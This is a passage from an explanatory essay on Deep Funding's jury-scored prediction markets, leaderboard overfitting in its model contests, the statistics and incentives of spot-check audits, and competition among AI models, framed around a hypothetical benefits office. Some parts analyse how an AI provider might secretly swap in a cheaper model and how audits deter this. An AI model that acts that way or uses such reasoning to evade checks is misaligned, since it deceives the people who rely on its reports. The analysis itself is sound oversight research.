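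The same team complained about how the organisers had divided the jury's answers into a published set and a hidden test set. The organisers had promised in the contest rules to divide each juror's answers in fixed proportions, but one juror had eight answers in the published set and two in the test set, while another's were split about evenly. The team didn't allege cheating, but whoever divides the answers can influence who wins, so competitors should be able to verify how it was done. The organisers could let competitors check this by publishing the program that makes the split and a hash of the hidden answers before the contest opens.

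Traders bet over $10,000 in the prediction market. The organisers gave ten model builders money to trade with, and five of them made a profit while three made a small loss, according to the operators' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers also supplied about $44,000 in liquidity, which is money that lets people trade without waiting for someone to take the other side, and got back about $38,000.

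The operators describe the missing $6,000 as the cost of information, which assumes that prices ended closer to the jury's answers than they began. The loss is some evidence that they did, because traders as a group can profit at the organisers' expense only if they mostly buy tokens that are too cheap and sell ones that are too expensive. But the loss doesn't show how close the final prices came to the jury's answers.

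### A contest to predict donations

Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for open-source software, held a related contest during its 23rd round, GG23. Competitors had to predict how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects. They had only 36 hours, between the end of applications on 31 March 2025 and the start of donations on 2 April.

The eleven models in the contest had errors ranging from 0.016 to 0.034, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual funding. An executive at Pond, the contest's platform, said guessing would usually score about 0.04, but this was a rule of thumb and nobody ran a random entry for comparison.

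This shows that models can predict the outcome of a grant round fairly well at short notice. It provides little evidence about distilled human judgement, because no jury was involved. The models predicted how much money projects would receive. The winning models relied on information such as a project's number of past donors, how much each had given and how much attention the project was getting online, so a popular but useless project would have scored well.

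The retrospective suggests using such predictions to catch cheating. If a project receives far more than the models predicted, the operators could check whether someone used fake accounts to donate, or even replace the round's result with the winning model's list. But a new project with real support would also look suspicious, since it has no history for a model to learn from. The retrospective also says that nobody has worked out how operators should choose between competing lists without taking the one that favours people they know.

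One reader replied that he had seen no demand from funders for simulated rounds, and that the real test would be whether funders were willing to pay for them. The organiser agreed that this was the hard question.

### GG24 and its $350,000

Gitcoin's next round, GG24, was the first to set aside a large sum for Deep Funding's prediction market to divide. The market was to split $350,000 among 98 repositories and the projects whose code they use.

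The operators used the pilot's winning model to help decide which repositories could take part. They carried over 44 from the pilot, collected 201 new candidates and used the model to select 80 of those. They then removed any that had been inactive for three months or were self-described apps, which left 53. They added Deep Funding's own repository by hand, for a total of 98. Grow the Pie, a project that analyses Ethereum data, was left out because its code is split across three repositories and none of them ranked high enough by itself.

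Three markets determine each payment. In the operators' example, traders in the first market give a project 10% of the fund, or $35,000. If traders in the second rate its originality at 80%, the project keeps $28,000, and the third market divides the other $7,000 among the projects whose code that project uses.

When the operators published their update, model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades. A market that thin is easy to manipulate. Suppose a project deserves 1% of the fund and its owner buys 10,000 of its tokens, pushing the price from 1 cent to 2 cents. At an average of 1.5 cents, the tokens cost $150. If the jury later settles on 1%, the tokens pay $100, so the owner loses $50 on the trade, but the extra percentage point is worth $3,500 in funding. Other traders would make only about $50 by pushing the price back down.

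The trick would stop being profitable only if moving the price that far took more than 700,000 tokens, which would cost $10,500. More liquidity would therefore help, but the operators acknowledge that the amount of liquidity has too much influence on the final shares. Prices hardly move from where they started if there is too much, and swing wildly if there is too little. The operators suggest trying a liquidity-sensitive version of Hanson's pricing formula.

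The round's rules include a protection against manipulation, but they are inconsistent about who can use it. Gitcoin first says that an evaluator's judgement may override the market if manipulation is suspected or volatility is high, but further down the same page it gives that power to the round's operator. An evaluator's ruling keeps the jury in charge, whereas an operator's ruling returns the decision to the kind of central committee that Deep Funding was meant to replace. One of the operators also sits on the three-person committee that decides which jurors' answers are good enough to settle the bets.

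The jury and the market also shared a source. The market's starting prices came from the pilot's winning model. Drips links that model's list of shares to a repository belonging to David Gasquez, a data scientist who also won the GG23 contest. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg explains that his jury app showed an AI recommendation beside each comparison, based on Gasquez's weights. If few people trade and many jurors follow the recommendations, the market will seem to predict the jury well just because both started from one person's models.

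The operators planned to publish the jury's answers and settle the bets when the next round, GG25, ended. A search in December 2026 found no final allocations, so it is unclear how the $350,000 was divided, whether anyone used the override, and how closely the prices matched the jury's answers.

### Competitors who copied the jury

GG24 also had a contest for models, and some competitors fitted their entries to published jury data. The organisers converted the jury's comparisons into a share for each project, then added up the differences between those shares and those in each competitor's entry. On 3 June 2026, before the contest closed, they released the jury's shares for 50 of the 98 repositories.

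A competitor called Achankun spent three months reducing his error from 0.4297 to 0.2555. He writes in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that he then copied the published shares for 50 repositories and gave each of the other 48 almost nothing. His error fell to about 0.00000000005, which put him first on the public leaderboard, and he concluded that "the best model is the jury itself".

If the organisers had divided the $350,000 according to his list, 48 projects would have received less than a cent each. This did not hurt his score on the public leaderboard, because it covered only the repositories whose answers were already public. On a hidden test, if the jury thought the 48 projects deserved 30% of the fund between them, his list would be 0.3 too low on those projects and 0.3 too high on the other 50, for a total error of 0.6 (the worst possible is 2). The competitor in third place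 also kept the 50 published shares in proportion, but used a model to estimate the other 48, which should do better on a hidden test.

The contest on dividing credit among dependencies had the same weakness. It covered 83 repositories, and the organisers released the jury's exact answers for three of them about a week before the contest ended. An entrant called Ash worked out that the public score depended only on those three. His more general model, built from an analysis of all 83 projects' code, scored 0.36 on the leaderboard, which was worse than the 0.27 he had reached earlier by making small changes and watching the score. After studying the published answers and writing instructions for a language model based on them, he scored 0.0753.

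Anas, also in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, found another shortcut. The jury's app filled in an AI's estimates and asked jurors to correct them. Anas guessed that most jurors would change only a few numbers, so he used the AI's estimates as his main guide to the jury's answers. In the benefits office, this would be like showing jurors a draft decision and then rewarding the models that best predicted the draft.

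None of these competitors necessarily broke the rules, since the organisers had published the data for them to use. The organisers also sensibly held some answers back for the final ranking, a precaution that had caught at least one overfitted model in the pilot. Their mistake was to keep a public leaderboard running on answers everyone could read. To let outsiders check its scoring, an office can publish the jurors' decisions after each round closes and use new claims for the next.

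### Gasquez's objections

Gasquez took part in both the contest and the prediction market, and *Deep Funding* lists the problems he found. He has done well in these contests, so losing doesn't explain his criticism.

He objects that the results depend heavily on the aggregation formula, which turns the jurors' answers into one set of shares. Suppose three jurors compare projects A and B. Two say that B deserves twice as much as A, and the third says 999 times as much. The squared-log rule gives B about 15.9 times as much. The Huber formula, another common choice, squares small disagreements but makes the penalty for large ones grow only linearly. With the switch between the two set at 1, it gives B about 3.3 times as much. Taking the middle answer gives B twice as much. If A and B split $10,000, B would get about $9,400, $7,700 or $6,700, respectively.

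In the pilot, Yeung and colleagues used the Huber formula to settle the prediction market and the squared-log rule to score the contest, so the same prediction could be right in one and wrong in the other. Gasquez reports that under the Huber formula, the repository that holds Ethereum's improvement proposals got 30% of the total, which jurors did not consider reasonable. He wants a proper process for choosing the formula. At a minimum, the organisers should announce the formula before anyone sees the jury's answers, since someone who knows the answers can pick a formula that makes a particular entrant win.

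Another complaint is that the market may reward early entry more than a good model. Suppose a token starts at 1 cent, the jury will eventually say 5%, and it takes 1,000 tokens to move the price by a cent. The first trader has a crude model and buys until the price reaches 4 cents. She pays an average of 2.5 cents for 3,000 tokens that turn out to be worth 5 cents each, for a profit of $75. A later trader with a perfect model buys the next 1,000 at an average of 4.5 cents and makes $5.

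The first trader arguably should be paid more, because she corrected most of the error in the price. But if her crude model uses only public data that everyone has, she is earning money for speed. People with better models may then decide that the market isn't worth their time, as Gasquez fears. A contest in which everyone submits by the same deadline avoids this.

His most basic objection is that nobody can tell whether the final shares are any good. He asks for predictions that could turn out to be false, so that Deep Funding could be compared with other ways of dividing money. He adds that if the organisers already have enough comparisons to work out a share for every project, they could skip the market and pay the projects directly.

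The organisers have partly answered that last point in print. Niemerg argues that a market lets the jury judge fewer questions, because traders will also move the prices on the rest. This is a good reason to use a market for thousands of dependencies, which are too many for any jury to judge. It is a weaker reason for the 98 main repositories, where jurors had already made about 200 comparisons by the time of the operators' update.

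It is not yet clear whether the right projects got the money. The GG24 update measures success only by the numbers of evaluators, evaluations and traders and the amount of money bet. As a fairly easy first test, the organisers could hold back some of the jury's comparisons and see which predicts them best: the market's final prices, its starting prices, or shares calculated directly from the jury's other answers. If the final prices don't beat both alternatives, there is little reason to pay for the market. Passing this test would show only that the market predicts the jury well. The organisers would still need other evidence, such as what happens to the projects later, to find out whether the jury was right.

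Gasquez also suggests letting developers, funders and users each maintain their own set of shares, so that whoever gives the money can choose between them. Buterin has moved in a similar direction. In a post on X after the GG23 retrospective came out, he praised Deep Funding for rewarding merit and for using AI in a way that leaves people in control, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. But he thought it was unrealistic at present to assume, as the design did, that a large community would agree to put its money into a single mechanism. A benefits office doesn't have that problem, because claimants can't choose which office decides their claims, but this also means they can't go elsewhere if the jury's standard is bad.

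## How many spot checks are enough

The benefits office planned to have jurors decide roughly 1,000 of its million claims. Whether that is enough depends on whether the office wants to find errors, learn which model is best, or make carelessness and cheating too risky to be worthwhile, because each goal needs a different number of checks.

### Finding rare errors

Suppose a share r of all claims is wrong and reviewers check n claims at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − r of landing on a correct claim, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − r)^n. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

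1 − (1 − r)^n.

If 0.1% of the million claims are wrong, 1,000 people have received a wrong decision. Reviewers who check 100 claims miss every one of these errors about 90% of the time. With 1,000 checks they still miss them all about 37% of the time, and they need about 3,000 checks to get this down to 5%.

Setting (1 − r)^n to 0.05 in the same formula and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. So if n random checks find no errors, the office can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. Among the million claims, there could still be up to about 3,000 wrong decisions if 1,000 checks find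 no errors, or 30,000 if only 100 checks are done.

If reviewers find a single mix-up of names and trace it to the search tool, they can fix the fault that causes all the others. An office might therefore care less about the number of errors than about whether there are kinds of error it has never seen. It can estimate the chance that the next claim will show a new kind with a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of checks. If 1,000 checks have found five kinds of error and three of those appeared only once, the chance is about 3 in 1,000.

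The Good–Turing estimate is meant for a fixed number of checks, but testers usually look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied. Each look gives them another chance to be misled by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the testers look. On records of real sessions with coding agents, it was tighter than a Good–Turing limit corrected for repeated looks. The limit applies only to the system tested, so the office would have to start again after any update that could introduce new kinds of error.

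An AI model can check large samples cheaply, but it doesn't work well for rare errors. Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. If 0.1% of a million claims are decided wrongly, it flags 900 wrong decisions and nearly 20,000 correct ones. If the error rate doubles, the share of claims it flags rises only from 2.09% to 2.18%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to allow for both kinds of mistake when testing whether a failure rate exceeds a limit, but no correction can recover much from a difference that small. Human checkers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that their mistakes carry through into the results.

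### Telling two models apart

Suppose one model matches the jurors on 80% of claims and another on 75%. Over a million claims the gap amounts to 50,000 decisions, so the office has good reason to find out which model is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation. If the two models' results are independent, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is

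√(0.80 × 0.20 / n + 0.75 × 0.25 / n).

With 100 checks, the standard error is 5.9 percentage points, more than the gap itself. The worse model would tie or come out ahead about one time in five. Researchers conventionally treat a gap as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, and a 5-point gap reaches that threshold at about 530 checks. Even then, the measured gap will fall short half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. To detect the gap 80% of the time, the office needs about 1,090 checks.

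Scoring both models on the same claims requires fewer spot checks. Neither model can do badly just because its claims were harder, and only the claims on which the models differ affect the comparison. Every decision either grants or refuses a claim, so when the models differ, exactly one matches the jurors. Models with these scores would differ on 35% of claims if their errors were independent. Real models tend to make mistakes on the same claims, so suppose they differ on only 15%, with only the better model right on 10% of all claims and only the worse one right on 5%.

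| | Models differ on 35% of claims | Models differ on 15% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Checks for an even chance of detecting the gap | 530 | 230 |
| Checks for an 80% chance | 1,090 | 460 |

This saving is typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that sharing the questions usually halves the variance (the square of the standard error), which halves the number of checks needed. It also found that, on a set of 164 programming problems, a model needs a lead of 11 percentage points to be clearly better if the two models answer different questions, and 8 points if they answer the same ones. If each model also answers every question many times and the tester averages the results, which reduces the noise from random variation in the answers, a lead of 2 to 4 points is enough. Averaging would suit the office because it takes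 computer time but no extra work from jurors.

The office could also rank the models with fewer checks. Of the 460 claims in the table's last row, the models differ on only about 70, and the other 390 don't help to rank them. The office could have both models decide every claim, then send jurors 70 chosen at random from those on which the models disagree. But the jurors would never see a claim on which both models made the same mistake, so the office couldn't use these checks to estimate either model's error rate.

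Comparing a dozen models means testing 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would still flag about three pairs as different, on average. Correcting for this requires a stricter threshold and therefore more checks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) tested six models on 1,497 shared questions, and the best led the worst by 5.3 points. After a standard correction, only 3 of the 15 pairs showed a clear difference.

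The numbers in the table also apply only if the claims are unrelated. If the office selects whole households, or all the claims from a few days, many of the checks will repeat the same information. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, and making up for that takes nine times as many questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors people usually report for language models are 40 to 60% too small. An office that relied on standard errors that small would need roughly three to six times as many checks as it thought.

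### Making cheating a bad bet

Checks can also influence people who know that they might face one. Suppose somebody gains g by cheating on a claim, the chance of a check is p, and a check always exposes the cheating. If nobody checks, the cheat keeps g. If somebody does, the cheat loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

pF ≥ (1 − p)g.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives an equivalent condition, with an extra term for any difference in cost between preparing an honest report and a false one.

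If the office checks 100 of its million claims, p is 1/10,000 and the penalty must be at least 9,999 times the gain. Suppose an outside firm runs the office's model and could save 1 cent per claim by secretly using a cheaper one. A penalty of $99.99 for each claim caught would remove the incentive. But if a caseworker can earn a $500 bribe by getting one claim granted, the penalty would have to be about $5 million, which no caseworker could pay. If the harshest penalty available is dismissal, which would cost him $50,000, the office has to check about 1% of claims, or 10,000 a year.

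The firm is also easier to catch because it has to cheat many times to save much money. If it uses the cheaper model on 100,000 claims, it saves only $1,000, and the chance that at least one of those claims is spot-checked is over 99.9%. The caseworker cheats once, so the chance of a check is 1 in 10,000.

A check may fail to expose the cheating, so p has to be the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and has an 80% chance of noticing a fault in any control inspected. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and about 69% over three yearly audits. Both more inspections and better ones raise this chance.

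According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), people's behavior depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, but combinations with the same product are not equally good for society. One reason to avoid rare checks with enormous penalties is that a checker's mistake could ruin an honest person.

Heavier penalties can also fail because the inspector responds to them. If few people cheat, an inspector who has to pay for each check will consider most checks a waste of money and make fewer, so cheating becomes worthwhile again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the simplest model, a larger penalty reduces the number of checks but not the amount of cheating, which depends only on what the inspector gains and loses by checking. The office can avoid this by committing to a fixed number of checks,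 even if they rarely find anything.

### When the whole reward depends on the checks

In a model market, developers earn nothing from unchecked claims. Suppose the office has $100,000 in prizes and pays $100 each time a model's answer matches the jurors' decision on one of the 1,000 claims they decide. A developer could save 1 cent of computing per claim by having the model guess. Each claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decided by jurors, so a wrong guess loses the developer 10 cents on average. Even if half the guesses are right, guessing loses an average of 5 cents per claim, which is more than the 1 cent saved.

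If jurors decided only 100 claims, the office could pay $1,000 for each match, and a wrong guess would still cost a developer 10 cents on average. The incentive to work carefully therefore depends on the total prize money and very little on the number of checks. With few checks, however, winning depends more on luck, and good developers may stop entering.

By the same arithmetic, a developer who takes $500 to have the model grant one particular claim also loses only 10 cents of prize money on average, so the market does little to deter this. The office would need a separate penalty, as it would for the caseworker.

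### Why paying for agreement with peers can backfire

Jurors are expensive, so an office might try to use fewer checks by also rewarding reviewers for agreeing with one another, which economists call peer prediction. If everyone else reviews carefully, a reviewer does best by reviewing carefully too. But reviewers can also agree by all following the same superficial cue, for example by approving every refusal that comes with a long explanation.

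Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem in courses where students grade each other's work. Each student can make an effort and get useful information about an essay, or just glance at its length and formatting, which every other student can also see. The researchers proved that for any scheme that uses only the students' reports, and whose designer doesn't know in advance how those reports will be distributed, there are situations in which all the students would be better off if they all just glanced.

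They then compared two schemes in which a teaching assistant regrades some of the essays at random. Both reward students for matching the assistant on those. On the rest, one pays a fixed amount and the other pays for agreement with fellow students. With fixed pay, the lowest check rate that makes careful work worthwhile is

p = cost of the effort / (average pay for careful work on a checked item − average pay for the best lazy answer on a checked item).

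They proved that a scheme with peer comparison needs at least as many spot checks as fixed pay if, when effort is free and nobody checks, the lazy arrangement is stable and everyone prefers it to honest grading. They showed that, under mild conditions, this result covers all of the roughly dozen general-purpose peer schemes they knew of. Fixed pay also gives a stronger guarantee, since careful work is then a student's best choice whatever the others do.

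Suppose the office pays reviewers $10 whenever a spot check shows that they match a trusted reviewer. Careful reviewers match 90% of the time and earn an average of $9 per check, while those who follow the cue match half the time and earn $5. If reviewers value the extra effort of careful work at 80 cents per review, the office has to check 0.80 / (9 − 5), or 20%, of their reviews to make that effort worthwhile.

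Now suppose the office also pays $10 for matching a colleague on each unchecked review. If everyone follows the cue, they always collect. A reviewer who starts working carefully would match the others only half the time, losing $5 on average per unchecked review. She would gain from the change only if the office checked more than about 64% of reviews. Above about 45%, the reviewers as a group would earn more, after the cost of their effort, if they were all careful than if they all followed the cue. Peer comparison more than doubles the number of checks the office needs.

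Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) viewed peer comparison more favourably in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They score each scheme by the share of tasks an employer would have to check to motivate workers equally well, so a scheme that scores 0.2 motivates workers as well as checking 20% of tasks. In their simulations of 50 workers making a fair amount of effort, simply paying workers for agreeing with each other did better than checking 60% of tasks. The scores were much lower when everyone made little effort, because a worker's pay then depended on how well she matched other people's near-random answers.

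Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to three assumptions that Gao and colleagues make. First, Gao and colleagues add up the pay for each task, whereas Xu and colleagues pay workers by rank, which usually motivates people for less money. Second, Gao and colleagues keep the pay for a checked task fixed, although an employer who checks half as often could pay twice as much per check. Third, Gao and colleagues assume that lazy workers all see the same cue. In the simulations, lazy workers answered at random, so they had no easy way to agree.

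For the benefits office, the last assumption matters most. Xu and colleagues accept that cues that take little effort to use are common, and give the example of people who rate chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound. Reviewers who all see the AI's recommendation have an even better cue, since they can match one another perfectly by accepting it every time. An office that shows them the recommendation should pay them only for matching trusted checks.

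### Choosing which claims to check

| Method | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A fair estimate of the error rate, including errors nobody expected | Almost every individual error, if errors are rare |
| Risk-weighted (more checks where errors seem likely) | Finding many errors with few checks | Errors in claims that look safe |
| Challenge-triggered | Errors that harm somebody who notices and complains | Wrongly granted claims, and people who don't know they can challenge |

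The AI checker described earlier would be a reasonable guide for risk-weighted checks. It flagged about 21,000 claims, of which 900 were wrong. If the office uses 800 of its 1,000 checks on those claims and 200 on the other 979,000, it will find about 34 errors, whereas 1,000 random checks would find about one. The 3.4% error rate in this sample overstates the rate among all claims, because most of the checks are on flagged claims. To correct for this, the office can weight each error by the number of claims that each check represents. Each check on a flagged claim represents about 26 claims, so the 34 errors represent about 900. Each check on an unflagged claim represents about 4,900, so a single error there would raise the estimate from 900 to 5,800. With only 200 checks on unflagged claims, the estimate is therefore unstable.

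*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this problem by using earlier checks to choose later ones. It checks most often where the human answer is hardest to predict, gives every item at least a small chance of a check, and reweights the results. On a set of people's preferences between chatbot answers, it needed about 870 human judgements to reach a given precision, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. Testers can also stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

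If the office never checks the claims that look safe, reweighting can't help. The woman's refusal in March might well have looked safe, since her namesake's earnings were too high for benefits. The AI checker would have flagged it only if it had compared the tax record with her payslips.

The chance of a check can also depend on what a reviewer reports. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies how to set a different chance for each possible report when every audit costs money. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), students grade work as good or bad and earn a reward only when a teaching assistant checks a grade and agrees with it. In one example, 80% of the work is good, so a lazy student would be tempted to call everything good. Checking "bad" grades more often gives students a better chance of earning the reward for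 an honest "bad". With three students per assignment, checking about 29% of the "bad" grades and 10% of the "good" ones motivated students as well as checking half of all grades, and the teaching assistant had to grade only 18% of the assignments instead of 50%.

Checkers can also look for disagreement. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) lists this as one way to discourage cheating when people competing for a prize also judge each other. An office uses the same method when it sends jurors the claims on which its models disagree, but the method fails when all the models make the same mistake.

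Challenges cost little if few people make them, and claimants know things about their own cases that no risk score contains. But people don't challenge payments they should not have received. Challenges have another weakness when outsiders have to watch for cheating. Some blockchain systems, for example, accept a batch of transactions unless somebody proves it wrong. If everyone were honest, watching would earn nothing, so people would stop watching and cheating would become profitable. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) cites an analysis that found the best strategy in most such systems is to cheat some of the time. The paper proposes random checks instead, including for companies that sell answers from AI models.

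Random checks and challenges can also work together. In the design analysed in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), companies that run AI models for others put down a deposit, which they can lose if a random audit or a challenge exposes cheating. They must wait before withdrawing it, so they can't cheat and leave immediately. More challenges make honesty easier to sustain. With fewer random audits, only companies that care more about their future income stay honest.

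## When competition between models corrects errors and when it adds them

Suppose the benefits office uses three models that each get 10% of claims wrong, and it follows the majority. If the models make their mistakes independently, two or more will be wrong about the same claim only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the two extra models add cost without improving accuracy.

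Competition also changes the models, because developers copy whatever wins. Whether this helps or harms the office depends on whether careful or persuasive answers win.

### A doctor advised by drug companies

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, developed a theory of how competition can help a user even when none of the competitors shares her goals. In their example, a doctor asks several AI models how to treat her patients. The company behind each model wants the patients to get better but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs. Since each drug has only one manufacturer, these biases can cancel out.

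In a simple example, three companies each sell one drug. Each company values a prescription by how much it helps the patient, plus 3 points if the drug is its own.

| | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Value to company A | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Value to company B | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Value to company C | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Average value to the companies | 8 | 9 | 7 |

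Companies A and C would both steer the doctor away from the best drug. But the average in the last row is 1 point above the patient's benefit for every drug, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor would. This works only if all three companies take part. If company B offers no model, no weighting of the other two companies' goals puts drug B first.

The general condition allows unequal weights and a small error. Write u(a, y) for how good action a is for the user when the facts are y, and U₁(a, y) to U_k(a, y) for how good it is for each of k developers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

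|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. The error ε is small if some weighted mix of the developers' goals comes close to the user's own. In the drug example, each weight is 1/3, c is −1 point and ε is 0.

Now suppose the doctor tries every model and then uses only the one that serves her patients best. If all the models recommend drug A, company B can gain by offering an honest model. The doctor switches to it and prescribes drug B, which company B values at 11 points instead of 7.

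The same reasoning works in general. If no company can gain by changing its model, the doctor does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one. Suppose she did worse. Any company could then offer the aligned model, and she would choose it. Since no company would gain by doing so, each must value the present outcome at least as highly, and that outcome must also score at least as high on every weighted average of their goals. But one of those averages is the doctor's own goal plus a constant, and the aligned model scores higher on it, which is a contradiction.

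### What the guarantees assume

Collina and colleagues prove three results, all of which assume the condition above. They also assume that developers commit to their models before the user decides how to use them, and that the developers have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own model.

| How the user behaves | What else must hold | How well she does |
|---|---|---|
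| She consults all the models and makes the best possible use of them | A perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best choice, given everything she and the models know | At most 2ε worse than with that model |
| She consults all the models, reports her beliefs honestly, and usually picks the option that looks best | What she knows and what the models know overlap, so each is less useful to someone who has the other | Close to the best possible, with extra losses from short conversations and imperfect choices |
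| She tests all the models, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | At most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model |

The guarantee in the middle row is very weak in practice. Suppose the doctor is choosing among three drugs and wants a 90% chance of estimating the value of each to within 0.1. The paper's formulas guarantee this only after about 90 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may work much better than the worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

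The last row most closely matches an office that tries several suppliers and signs a contract with one. That case requires the office to know how well each model would serve it, which spot checks are supposed to measure.

Combining biased advice isn't enough to correct errors; the advisers also have to respond to each other. In another example from the paper, a judge hears from a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the two advisers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too, which makes his advice just reliable enough for the judge to follow when he calls someone innocent. The judge gets two thirds of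 cases right, no more than if she had convicted everyone without listening.

### Testing whether a good mix exists

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match a person better than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated these scores as the user's. The same model then scored the scenarios under 100 reworded versions of the instructions, each representing an imperfect attempt to copy the user. The best weighted mix of all 100 versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version.

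Since one language model played both the user and her imitators, this test gives little evidence about people. A second test used real people's average film ratings, and the best mix reduced the error by about 71%. A third compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models, and again a mix usually came closer to their answers than any single model did.

A simple average didn't always help, and for the films it was worse than the best single version. The researchers found the good mixes by fitting the weights to the user's own answers. An office would have to get such answers from jurors, much as Deep Funding does for its scoring rule.

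They also simulated the competition itself with up to six developers. Each developer started with the model that suited it best, and they took turns making changes that won over the user. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and in most cases she gained a lot as soon as a second developer entered. The simulations covered only a few possible situations and actions. The researchers acknowledge that real developers may never reach an equilibrium, and that real users don't make perfect use of the models' output.

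### Users who want different things

The theory so far assumes a single user, or many users who want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends it to users who disagree, and finds that the result depends on whether developers can give each user a different model.

Every user does nearly as well as she would with a model that is aligned to her but knows only what all the developers know, as long as two conditions hold. Each developer's goal must split into separate parts for separate users, and each user's goal must be close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her.

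If all users must share the same models, they can all get almost no benefit under the same condition. For example, two companies might know which treatment works while two doctors don't. The first company wants the first doctor to know, but cares more about keeping the second from finding out. The second company has the same preferences with the doctors swapped. Anything one doctor learns from a model, the other can learn too, so both companies offer useless models, and neither gains by changing its own.

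A stronger condition, that each developer's goal is itself close to a weighted mix of the users' goals, prevents this if developers can reveal everything they know. Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on opinion polls, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the developers. The errors were 30% to 40% larger for the stronger condition.

A benefits office has to apply the same rules to everyone, so it resembles the case with shared models. The office chooses the model, not the claimants, so competition would serve the office's goals. If the office mainly wants to spend less, the model that refuses the most claims may win.

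### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers can also miss the user's goal by accident. Collina and colleagues show that if each developer aims at that goal and misses at random, an equal mix of enough models will come close to it. For three drugs and 100 possible medical conditions, their formula shows that about 1,900 models are enough to get within 0.05 of the doctor's goal with 95% probability. This result requires the models to miss independently of one another.

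Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models don't make errors independently. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

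Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. An office that chooses the best model from each of several developers may therefore get less variety than it expects. However, random guessing is a weak baseline for judging this agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people choose those too.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, but anyone whom all the models wrongly ranked low was rejected by every employer.

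In the benefits office, two models that are both wrong about a claim always agree, since each can only grant or refuse it. The useful measure there is how often they are wrong on the same claims. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured something closer to this by giving GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

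This figure probably overstates how many faults the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). If two people forecast 50% for every toss of a fair coin, their errors are identical, although neither has made a mistake. The correlation on benefit claims, where the documents usually settle the answer, could be quite different. The three models are also old.

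### How many independent models an office really has

A correlation can be turned into an effective number of independent models. Suppose n models are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ², and each pair of models has error correlation c. The variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)c) / n.

For m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

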